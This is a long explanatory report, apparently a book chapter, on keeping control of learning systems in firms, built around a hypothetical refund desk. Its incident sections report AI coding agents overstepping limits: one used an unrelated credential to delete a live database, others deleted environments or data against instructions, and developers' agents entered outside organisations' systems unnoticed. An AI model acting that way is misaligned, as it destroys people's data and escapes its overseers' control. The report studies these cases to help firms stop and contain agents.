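Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of old code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked. The new code reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on.

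From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not show account limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

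Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the router, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades.

Each trade cost Knight about $115 on average, less than two refund claims. The total loss was so large because the router made nearly 90,000 trades a minute, losing about $10 million in that time. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting the router after ten minutes would have limited it to about $100 million.

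Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, which brokers had to follow from July 2011. The rule required controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders above preset capital limits. Brokers also had to describe their controls in writing, review them regularly and have the chief executive certify them every year. In its first review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The SEC also found that Knight had not given its engineers the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

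The router was ordinary software, which shows that a firm can lose control even of a system that doesn't learn. When a system does learn, searching for the cause during the failure is even less promising, because there may be no faulty line of code to find. But a firm can stop a failure without knowing its cause. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the AI company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, which it had been testing.

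### When a single action does the damage

Stopping the agent quickly would not have helped PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its live database. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a test environment. It ran into a login problem, found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The backups were in the same volume, so PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane helped rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

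Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the deletion but not about the credential or the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway credential gave full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, such as those limited to a single project, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. He also says that Railway keeps separate backups elsewhere and recovered all the data.

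Independent coverage added little evidence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relied largely on Crane's post, and Tom's Hardware reported the recovery and quoted Railway. Crane also published the agent's list of the rules it had broken. Language models write such lists when asked afterwards, so the list is weak evidence of the cause. The deletion command, which both companies reproduce, is much better evidence.

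Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had explained this difference to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs as well.

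Amazon both supplied and deployed the coding agent reportedly involved in a December 2025 outage at its cloud business, AWS. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let the agent, Kiro, fix a problem by itself, and that it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper said the outage lasted 13 hours and that there had been at least one other. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* notes that the story relied on four sources.

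Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the incident briefly interrupted one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and denied that there was a second outage. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but in both accounts somebody had wider access than they should have.

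In other cases too, an agent doing test or development work reached live data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records that in July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion in a post cited in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*, an engineer reported a year later that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had emptied his live database during a local test because the test settings pointed to it. In these cases people had distinguished test systems from live ones, but the agent still had access to the live ones.

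Catalogues of incidents cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble. Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the rate in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. In 20,574 real coding sessions, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer had to object or correct the agent. About 90 percent of these took extra effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage. The count leaves out any damage that developers never noticed.

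### How quickly firms notice and respond

Agents often give no sign that something has gone wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving files. In 68 percent of the cases where the agent's reaction was described, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

| | Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) | Salt Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | More than 380 security and technology professionals |
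| An agent exceeded its limits | 65%, including 36% who caught it before it did harm | 49.8%, confirmed or suspected, in the past year |
| Automatic response | 32.2% can detect and contain such an action within minutes | 17.5% can stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly |
| Tracing what happened | 46% cannot easily produce a full record of an agent's past 30 days | 12.5% can consistently trace an agent's full path |

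In the EMA survey, 54.5 percent of respondents needed hours and manual work to contain an agent. At the refund desk, that delay accounts for the difference between the two columns of the loss table. The EMA figures come from TechInformed and Infosecurity Magazine, and the others come from ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*.

Cequence Security paid for EMA's survey, the source of the earlier figures on firms' confidence in their agents' access, and Salt Security owns Salt Labs. Both companies sell security products, so alarming results help them too. The results for automatic responses also differ by almost half, perhaps because the questions were different.

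In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 11 percent of respondents said they automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope, according to The Paypers.

Better evidence on detection comes from CERT-In, India's computer emergency agency, which reported in October 2026 that AI developers' agents had entered Indian organisations' systems during research and evaluations. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, none of those organisations had noticed. But CERT-In learned of these cases from the developers, so its sample may leave out organisations that caught an agent themselves. An intruder may also be harder to spot than a fault in a system the organisation runs.

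### What a working stop needs

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a safe halt. Perez examined 40 sets of AI rules from five jurisdictions and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart, so firms must work this out themselves. Suppliers publish little to help them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-related information on 30 leading agents and found nothing public for 135 of 240 entries.

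Reviewers at the refund desk should be able to pause payments without asking a manager. A needless one-hour pause sends 28 claims to clerks, which costs about $42 in wages. Waiting an hour during a real fault costs $1,680. If we ignore the annoyance to customers, pausing is worthwhile when the reviewer thinks there is at least a 1 in 40 chance that the fault is real. Restarting is less urgent and can wait for a manager.

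Giving people permission to stop the system may not be enough. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes. Any of them could have pressed the marked stop button, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. The man later died. The retailer should make someone on each shift responsible for stopping the system and give that person a written list of warning signs to act on, such as hourly payouts reaching twice their normal level.

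If the retailer switches off only the model, payments already in the queue will still go out. A block in the payment software holds all payments, whichever program sent them. Some claims will have been paid but still be marked as open, and the system might pay them again after a restart. The retailer can prevent this by giving each claim a number that the payment software accepts only once. Before anyone attempts a repair, staff should save the logs, the instructions and the agent's memory.

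Other systems may rely on the one that stops. The retailer's warehouse, for example, may wait for the refund desk to close a claim before putting the returned goods back on sale. The supplier can also withdraw a model without warning. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. One had been public for three days, so few firms can have depended on it yet. A second agent may not be a safe substitute, because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on models from the same three families.

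### Reversing actions and falling back on staff

Undo functions do not always reverse everything an AI agent did. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using agents' recovery features in real work. Recovery was complete in 19 reports, partial in 54 and unsuccessful in 45, and the other 10 were unclear. Returning to an earlier state worked fully in one of 15 reports. In one failure, the undo command of the coding tool Aider also erased the user's own unsaved changes. Logs had the best results, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because they let people work out what to repair. Most of the reports are complaints on software projects' pages, where people seldom write about successful recoveries, so these numbers are not failure rates.

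Hapuarachchi also found that none of the 38 tools in practical use could reverse what an agent had already done in an outside system. At the refund desk, that includes every payment that has reached a customer's card. The retailer can ask for the money back, but it is easier to delay sending it. If the payment software holds each approved refund for H hours, the loss becomes

r × h × (T − H) + I

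when T is longer than H, and only I when it is not. With a 24-hour hold, a fault that staff stop after ten hours costs no refund money at either speed, provided they cancel the bad payments in time. At the ordinary rate they would have 280 held claims to sort, or about 14 hours of work. Customers would wait a day longer, which still fits the mandate's two-day deadline. The hold has to cover every route to a payment, since Railway's 48-hour delay did nothing for PocketOS while programs could bypass it.

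If the retailer stops the system, its claims still have to be settled. The checks described so far give the desk's clerks about 170 hours of work a month, or roughly one full-time job. A clerk who settles 20 claims an hour can settle 160 in a day, but 667 arrive. The backlog would grow by about 500 claims a day, and faster if the clerks are out of practice. The retailer could train staff from other departments to help, or keep a simple rule-based program that pays small, recent claims and leaves the rest to people. That program also needs regular testing, or it may malfunction when it is switched on, as Power Peg did.

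### Withdrawing access at retirement

Power Peg could still run nine years after Knight stopped using it, and firms now leave unused AI agents in place in much the same way. Infosecurity Magazine reports that firms in EMA's survey had paused or ended about 30 percent of their agent pilots, and that many of those agents kept their credentials and access to live systems. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 21 percent of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents and 19 percent were highly confident that they retired them fully.

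The retailer should record each credential on the day the system gets it, because nobody will remember them all later. When the retailer retires the system, staff cancel each credential with the service that issued it, because deleting it from the system's settings would leave any other copies working, like the one the agent found at PocketOS. Staff then try the old credentials to confirm that they fail, and remove the system's scheduled tasks and unused code.

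### A drill for the refund desk

The retailer can test all of this in one morning. An auditor submits fake claims at 28 an hour, so that payouts roughly double. A deliberately faulty version of the system handles only these claims, approves them all and pays test cards that hold no real money. Reviewers know that drills take place but not when.

| What the auditor checks | Result the retailer wants |
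|---|---|
| Time until somebody notices | Under 30 minutes |
| Time from noticing to pausing payments | Under 5 minutes, without calling a manager |
| Payments that go out after the pause | None |
| Claims paid twice after the restart | None |
| Invented payments that staff find and reverse | All, by the next day |
| Real claims that clerks settle by hand for two hours | 20 an hour each, with no more errors than usual |
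| A credential cancelled during the drill | Fails on every system that used to accept it |

The first two times add up to T, which the retailer has so far had to guess. Repeated drills also help the retailer estimate how likely staff are to catch a failure in time, which the override calculation put at 50 percent. The estimate will stay rough for years. If staff pass five drills out of ten, the true chance could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. The right to override would then break even at a failure rate between one a year and one every four years.

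The auditor must also remove every invented claim before normal work resumes. In October 2011 Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks was still using the test data to quote prices on Monday morning. Knight corrected that system and added a line to a checklist, but the SEC found that it did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and the router failed ten months later.

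## Assigning authority and responsibility among people in the firm

The refund desk's drill depends on a reviewer who can pause payments without asking a manager. Someone more senior had to give the reviewer that power. A learning system can change who holds such powers in a firm, even if the organisation chart stays the same. Headquarters may take over decisions it used to leave to branches, or front-line staff may settle cases they used to pass upwards, but someone must still answer for the results.

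### Why headquarters may take decisions back

Head offices leave many decisions to local managers because those managers know more about local conditions. If a system sends the same information to head office, head office has less reason to delegate. *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2021) presents a model in which a manager can also lose authority when the firm automates the ordinary work below the manager, but not the manager's own job.

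The firm in the model has a steady division and a division whose market keeps changing. It makes one decision for both, such as how often to redesign its products, and each division does better the closer that decision is to what its own conditions require. Only the manager of the changing division can observe the conditions in that market. The manager cares about that division's profit plus a share α of the other's, while the head of the firm values both equally. If the manager decides, the firm adapts too much to the changing market. If the head decides after hearing the manager's report, the manager has a reason to slant it, so the head gets only a rough idea of the market's conditions.

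An automated task in this model produces the same output whatever the firm decides. A head who keeps the decision should therefore automate the changing division, whose results then depend less on what only the manager knows. A head who hands over the decision should automate the steady division, to protect it from the manager's bias. Let ζ be the amount of automation, where 1 would automate a whole division. The head should keep the decision when

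ζ ≥ 5(α − 0.6)/α².

At any level of automation, the head should decide if α is below 0.6, and the manager should decide if it is above about 0.7. Automation changes who should decide only in the narrow range between these values. At α = 0.65, the head should take over once ζ passes 0.59, but the paper's profit formulas imply that the choice makes little difference to profit. The table gives the loss from imperfect decisions, as a percentage of what a division without automation gains from high productivity.

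| Automation (ζ) | Loss if the manager decides | Loss if the head decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.42 | 17.59 |
| 0.5 | 11.50 | 11.51 |
| 0.8 | 5.66 | 5.65 |

Automation removes about two-thirds of the loss under either arrangement, and the choice of who decides changes it by 1 percent at most. In the model, automating therefore gives a firm little reason to reorganise. The model's result on communication is more useful. When the head decides, automating the changing division widens the gap between what the head and the manager want, so the manager's reports become less informative and the firm adapts less to its market.

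### Why front-line staff may need fewer experts above them

The case for decentralisation starts from the theory of *knowledge hierarchies*, which the economist Luis Garicano set out in 2000. Workers try each problem first and pass the ones they cannot solve to an expert. If a worker can solve a share x of problems, and each question takes an expert t times as long as a worker spends on a problem, one expert can support

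1/((1 − x)t)

workers. Suppose clerks can settle 90 percent of claims themselves and each question takes half as long as a claim. One expert can then support 20 clerks. If a system helps the clerks settle 95 percent, one expert can support 40, and more decisions end with the clerk.

The effect depends on how much knowledge the system has. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to Garicano's model. AI with about the same knowledge as an ordinary worker takes over routine work and pushes some people into solving exceptional problems. The best experts move to supporting the AI, so the remaining workers get help from less able experts. AI with as much knowledge as an expert answers the workers' questions, and some experts go back to routine work. If AI is only allowed to advise, the least knowledgeable people gain most, but total output is lower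 than if it is also allowed to work alone.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add the cost of checking for mistakes. Suppose the AI does a share r of all tasks, starting with the easiest, and gets a share h of them wrong. Workers check every result, which takes v of the time the task would have taken by hand, and redo the wrong ones, which takes w. The worker time needed per task falls from 1 to

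1 − r + (v + hw)r.

The firm then hires fewer but more knowledgeable workers. They have to know enough to check the AI's work, and paying for knowledge is cheaper when fewer people need it. The cost figures behind one of the paper's charts, with an error rate of 20 percent, give these results:

| Share of tasks the AI does | Share of problems each worker must be able to solve | Workers per 100 tasks | Experts per 100 tasks | Workers per expert |
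|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 100 | 30 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 49% | 82 | 25 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 60% | 74 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 80% | 65 | 10 | 6.5 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises, and warn firms against removing management layers early. In this example the fall is too small to matter much. The change in whom the firm hires is larger, and it is the opposite of what happens if the AI assists workers, answers their questions or speeds up the experts. In those three cases the firm can hire less knowledgeable workers, who at first need more help from above. The model has workers check everything the AI does, which the refund desk does not have the resources to do.

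Evidence on hiring fits the first case. Brynjolfsson and others, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that early-career employment fell by about 13 percent in the American occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. The decline occurred mainly where firms used AI to automate tasks. A firm that stops hiring juniors may later have nobody experienced enough to check the system.

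Managers also contribute by coordinating other people's work, which a count of solved problems doesn't measure. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an invented example with six coders, six writers and two coordinators who are poor at both coding and writing. The 12 specialists produce about 165 units without the coordinators, and the whole group produces 182, so each coordinator adds about eight units, although either would produce little more than two alone. A firm that chose whom to cut by individual output would cut the coordinators first.

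In the same example, the best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 people, where c is the members' average skill at coordinating. That gives six people at c = 0.75 and 34 at 0.95. AI agents with a c of 1 or more would remove this limit on size, and very large firms run mostly by AI could then outcompete other firms. Imas and colleagues report that today's agents still coordinate poorly, often losing context when they hand over work.

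### What happened in factories and offices

The largest study of how authority shifts, *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023), used US Census data on more than 25,000 factories. It found that authority moved to headquarters when factories made more use of software that forecasts demand, defects or staffing needs. According to the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, headquarters took more control of hiring, promotion and pay, and of advertising, prices and product mix. Plants spent less on managers. The managers who stayed decided less, but they had more exact targets, and their bonuses, promotions and dismissals depended more on meeting them.

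The correlation may instead arise because headquarters that already wanted more control bought the software to get it. An earlier version of the study, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, compares 2010 with 2015 and tests for this using increased government demand for data, which gives plants a reason to collect data regardless of what headquarters wants. The results held, but the test is not conclusive because government rules may also lead firms to centralise to comply with them.

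A Swiss study found the opposite. In *HR analytics*, Lehmann (2026) examined software that analyses data about staff, such as why people resign. In a survey of almost 500 firms, described in Lehmann's poster *HR-Analytics* (2026), firms that used this software delegated more. Top managers left more strategic decisions to middle managers, and employees without management duties made more of the operational ones. The clearest shifts were in planning work, defining tasks and investment. Lehmann adjusted for size, industry, technology, strategy and culture, but firms that trust their staff may also be more willing to share data with them.

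The two findings are compatible if authority goes to whoever receives the information. In the American factories, headquarters decided which data to collect. Lehmann advises firms that want to strengthen their staff's role to share the results with staff quickly, and to choose tools that support decisions over those that fully automate them. A chain of shops could test this explanation by introducing a system in randomly chosen branches first. It would show the output to branch managers in half of those branches and only to head office in the rest, and record who makes each kind of decision before and after.

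Newer figures are mostly about management layers. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which about 41 percent of employees said their companies had cut layers in the previous year. The survey does not show whether the decisions made in those layers moved to higher managers, to lower-level staff or to software. AI may not be the reason for the cuts. Quality Digest notes that technology companies had hired many middle managers during the pandemic boom.

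### Credit, concealment and blame

A system also creates agency problems between people. Suppose the head of customer service earns a bonus for keeping the refund desk's wage bill down. Reviewing the doubtful claims costs $3,000 a month and prevents $10,080 of losses. If those losses do not count against the desk, the manager can cancel the reviews and report a saving of $3,000, although the retailer is $7,080 worse off. The retailer can prevent this by charging the desk for errors an independent auditor finds in a random sample.

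Savings claimed early can disappear. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. It reversed the decision within weeks, after the staff union reported rising call volumes, and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate. Whoever introduced the system was probably not the best person to judge it, although no public evidence shows that a manager exaggerated its success.

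In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57 percent of employees said they had concealed their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. They have a reason to hide it, since people in the 13 experiments in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. A firm that wants accurate records therefore has to make sure that staff who admit to using AI don't do worse than those who hide it. Otherwise it will attribute the system's mistakes to employees and retrain them instead of the system.

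When something goes wrong, a team can blame the software. In an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), people who delegated a task escaped punishment for a bad result more easily if they had delegated it to a machine than to another person. Blame can also fall on the person nearest the failure, such as a clerk who has to approve hundreds of the system's decisions a day. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

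### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term *accountability sink* for an arrangement that makes responsibility disappear. For example, an airline passenger who loses a seat to overbooking complains to the gate staff, who didn't make the policy and cannot change it. The people who made it never hear the complaint. Davies argues that a sink works by cutting decision-makers off from the people they affect, so that what happens to those people has no influence on later decisions. In his view, people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

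The American health insurer Cigna is a good test case because a qualified person signed every decision. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a Cigna program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments, and marked claims that did not match. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. Spending three minutes on each would have taken 15,000 hours. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the process sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment.

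By Davies's rule, the doctors were hardly accountable, since nobody can reconsider a medical claim in about a second. Feedback from patients was also weak, since Cigna expected only about 5 percent of them to appeal, according to ProPublica. Executives were still responsible, because they had approved the process and could have changed the list, the time allowed or the program at any point. The doctors' signatures drew attention away from the executives. Cigna's program followed written rules, so a firm can create an accountability sink without a learning system. But a learning system makes the sink easier to defend, because managers can truthfully say that nobody wrote the rule that refused the claim.

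Rules that clerks cannot bend protect customers from favouritism and clerks from pressure, but the retailer still needs to know whether complaints ever reach somebody who can change those rules. An auditor could trace 20 complaints about refused refunds from start to finish. If clerks settled all 20 one at a time and nobody who can change the rules saw any of them, the desk has an accountability sink.

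### Managing workers through algorithms

Firms also use learning systems to direct their staff. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software for work that supervisors used to do, such as assigning tasks, rating performance and deciding who gets more shifts. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed the research and found six methods of algorithmic management, which serve three purposes.

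| Purpose | Methods | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Restricting, recommending | The screen hides some options and suggests an answer |
| Evaluate | Recording, rating | Software times each claim and scores each clerk |
| Discipline | Replacing, rewarding | Low scorers lose shifts and high scorers get bonuses |

The practice is now common well beyond delivery and taxi apps. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, published in 2025, about 90 percent of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. Many of the tools were simple, such as software that records working hours. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but 28 percent worried that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong one.

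In the factories that Labro and colleagues studied, the number of ordinary workers changed little, but plants that used more analytics hired more part-time and temporary staff. Many worked irregular hours, because managers could use the software to see when they needed extra people. The Kenan Institute quotes Labro calling this the "uberization" of the manufacturing workforce.

Workers may resist by ignoring the system's instructions, feeding it misleading data or organising. In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington told the television station WJLA that they regularly switched off their apps at the same time. The software registered a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers then switched the apps back on. If a retailer times the clerks at its refund desk, they might choose easy claims first or approve doubtful ones because approvals are quicker. The retailer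 would then be training its system on decisions that its own monitoring had distorted.

How managers present AI monitoring can affect how much autonomy people feel they have. In experiments by Schlund and Zitek (2024), people felt less autonomy and complained more when an AI monitored them than when a person did. The difference in autonomy disappeared when the monitoring was meant to give them feedback rather than judge them. The participants were not career employees, so the effect may be weaker or stronger where pay depends on the results of the monitoring.

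### What the law asks of the deploying firm

A firm cannot expect to escape responsibility by treating its system as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that the bereavement discount could be claimed after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this argument "a remarkable submission", found the airline negligent and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The case shows how judges may reason, but it settles little law because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts.

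The European Union's AI Act requires a firm that deploys a *high-risk* system to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The firm must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, tell workers before using it on them, and suspend it if it poses a serious risk. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it.

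These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, managing workers and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The dates are fixed, so firms should not count on another delay if technical standards are late.

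The Act covers a high-risk system already in use before its compliance date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. This gives firms a reason to introduce systems before December 2027 and then delay improving them. The rule also leaves unclear which updates to a learning system count as a change of design.

Other parts of the Act already apply. It has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025, and since August 2026 it has required that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), deploying firms must still take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI. The retailer's customers would have to know that they are writing to an AI agent, but the oversight duties would not cover the agent's decisions because a refund desk is not on the high-risk list. Software that rated the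 desk's clerks would probably count as high-risk.

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, a financial firm gives each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps in the areas it covers. In 2018 TSB Bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not made sure TSB obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's word about an update runs a similar risk.

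The UK regime for senior managers has no separate role for AI, so responsibility for it falls to the managers in charge of the business area and the technology function. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about the AI their firms use. A manager cannot easily judge what counts as a reasonable step when each update may change how the system behaves.

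### Who does what at the refund desk

Outside such regimes, firms often leave these roles undecided. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported by Help Net Security, 28 percent said their organisation would hold security or IT responsible for an AI agent's unwanted action, 25 percent named development or engineering, and 18 percent named the business or product owner. Fifteen percent did not know. These answers suggest that the business owners who want the agent's work done are less likely to be held responsible for its actions than the technical teams that connect it to the company's systems, though business managers might have answered differently.

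Records may not show afterwards who was responsible for a decision. At 43 percent of the organisations, agents used a shared or generic account, and at 31 percent they could act under an employee's identity. When an agent does that, the log shows the name of an employee who may have done nothing. The retailer should give its refund system its own account before assigning authority or responsibility to anyone.

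| Job | Who does it | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the system's use and each renewal | Chief operating officer | Test results from outside the refund desk |
| Set the limits | Head of customer service, with finance setting the caps on payments | Monthly figures on errors, referrals and complaints |
| Review claims | Clerks | Enough time for each claim, and the right to reverse a decision |
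| Check the reviews and choose the sample | Internal auditor | Access to every claim, including refused ones |
| Stop the system | A named reviewer on each shift | A pause control and a written list of warning signs |
| Restart it | Head of customer service | Evidence that the fault is gone |
| Answer for the results | Chief operating officer | The power to change any of the above |

The chief operating officer both approves the system and answers for it, because someone who answers for a system but cannot refuse or change it is only there to take the blame. Clerks who review claims can safely have the authority to stop the system too, since they see the first signs of trouble. Combining other roles causes problems.

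| One person should not both | Because |
|---|---|
| Earn a bonus on the desk's wage bill and decide how many claims to review | Cancelling worthwhile reviews raises the bonus |
| Choose the system and test it | A bad result would reflect on the choice |
| Review claims and audit the same claims | People tend to repeat their own mistakes |
| Stop the system and lose pay for slow work | Every pause costs the reviewer, and the money saved appears in someone else's figures |

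The last conflict arises when the desk's budget bears the extra wages from a pause but not the wrong refunds from a fault. A pause then never looks worthwhile to the desk, however likely the fault is, even though a needless pause costs the retailer far less than a real fault. The retailer can pay for pauses out of a central budget, and it should never count a false alarm against the reviewer who raised it.

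A smaller retailer might divide these jobs among only three people. The owner could approve the system, set its limits and answer for it. A clerk could review claims and stop payments, and an outside bookkeeper could check a sample each month. Whatever the size of the firm, each job needs a deputy, because people take holidays and resign. If the person who answers for the system leaves, the system's permission to pay claims on its own should lapse until somebody else accepts the job in writing.

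## Checking the whole organisation as a control system

The retailer has now named someone for every job at its refund desk. It can still lose money without any of those people noticing, because the fault may be in how the desk and another part of the firm work together.

Suppose a second learning system sets the retailer's prices and cuts the price of a kettle from $60 to $54. Each kettle costs the retailer $40. The retailer sells 1,500 kettles in the next two weeks, up from 1,000 in the previous two, so its profit on them rises from $20,000 to $21,000. But the retailer also promises to refund the difference if a price falls within two weeks of purchase. Of the 1,000 earlier customers, 400 claim their $6, and the refund system pays them $2,400. The pricing system has raised the profit it measures by $1,000 and the refund system has made no errors, yet the retailer is $1,400 worse off.

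Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". She attributes them to the design of the system and how its components interact. To find such faults, a firm has to examine the connections between its parts as well as the parts. Leveson developed one procedure for doing this, and Stafford Beer developed an earlier one.

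### Beer's five functions

Beer wanted to know what makes a system *viable*, which he defined as capable of independent existence. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) traces the question to an army unit of 180 soldiers he ran in the late 1940s, and then to his work in the steel industry. He concluded that every viable organisation needs five functions, which he numbered. The descriptions in this table follow *A Test of the Viable System Model* (Schwaninger and Scheef, 2016), which lists auditing separately as Three*.

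| Function | What it does | Who does it at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| One: operations | Does the work and manages it from day to day | The learning system settles clear claims and clerks settle the rest |
| Two: coordination | Keeps the operating units from working against each other | Both follow one returns policy, and claim numbers prevent double payments |
| Three: present management | Shares out resources and sets limits for the whole | The head of customer service, with finance setting the caps |
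| Three*: audit | Looks at the work directly instead of relying on reports | The internal auditor |
| Four: outlook | Watches the outside world and prepares for change | Nobody |
| Five: policy | Decides what the organisation is for, and balances Three against Four | The chief operating officer |

The retailer gave nobody the job of looking beyond the desk, so its staff learn of a price cut, a new courier or a new kind of fraud only from the claims, when it is already costing money. In the kettle case, the symptom is that payouts jump after every price cut even though the auditor finds no errors.

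Beer expected a missing outlook function to affect the people in charge of policy too. They have usually been promoted from day-to-day management. If nobody brings them news from outside, they have little to weigh against current operations, and they go back to the problems they know. At the retailer, the chief operating officer might start adjusting refund caps week by week. Beer compared such an organisation to a "decerebrate cat", which kicks when prodded but cannot plan.

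One person could fix this in an hour a week by collecting planned price changes, courier contracts and announcements from the AI supplier, and telling the pricing team how much its price cuts cost in refunds.

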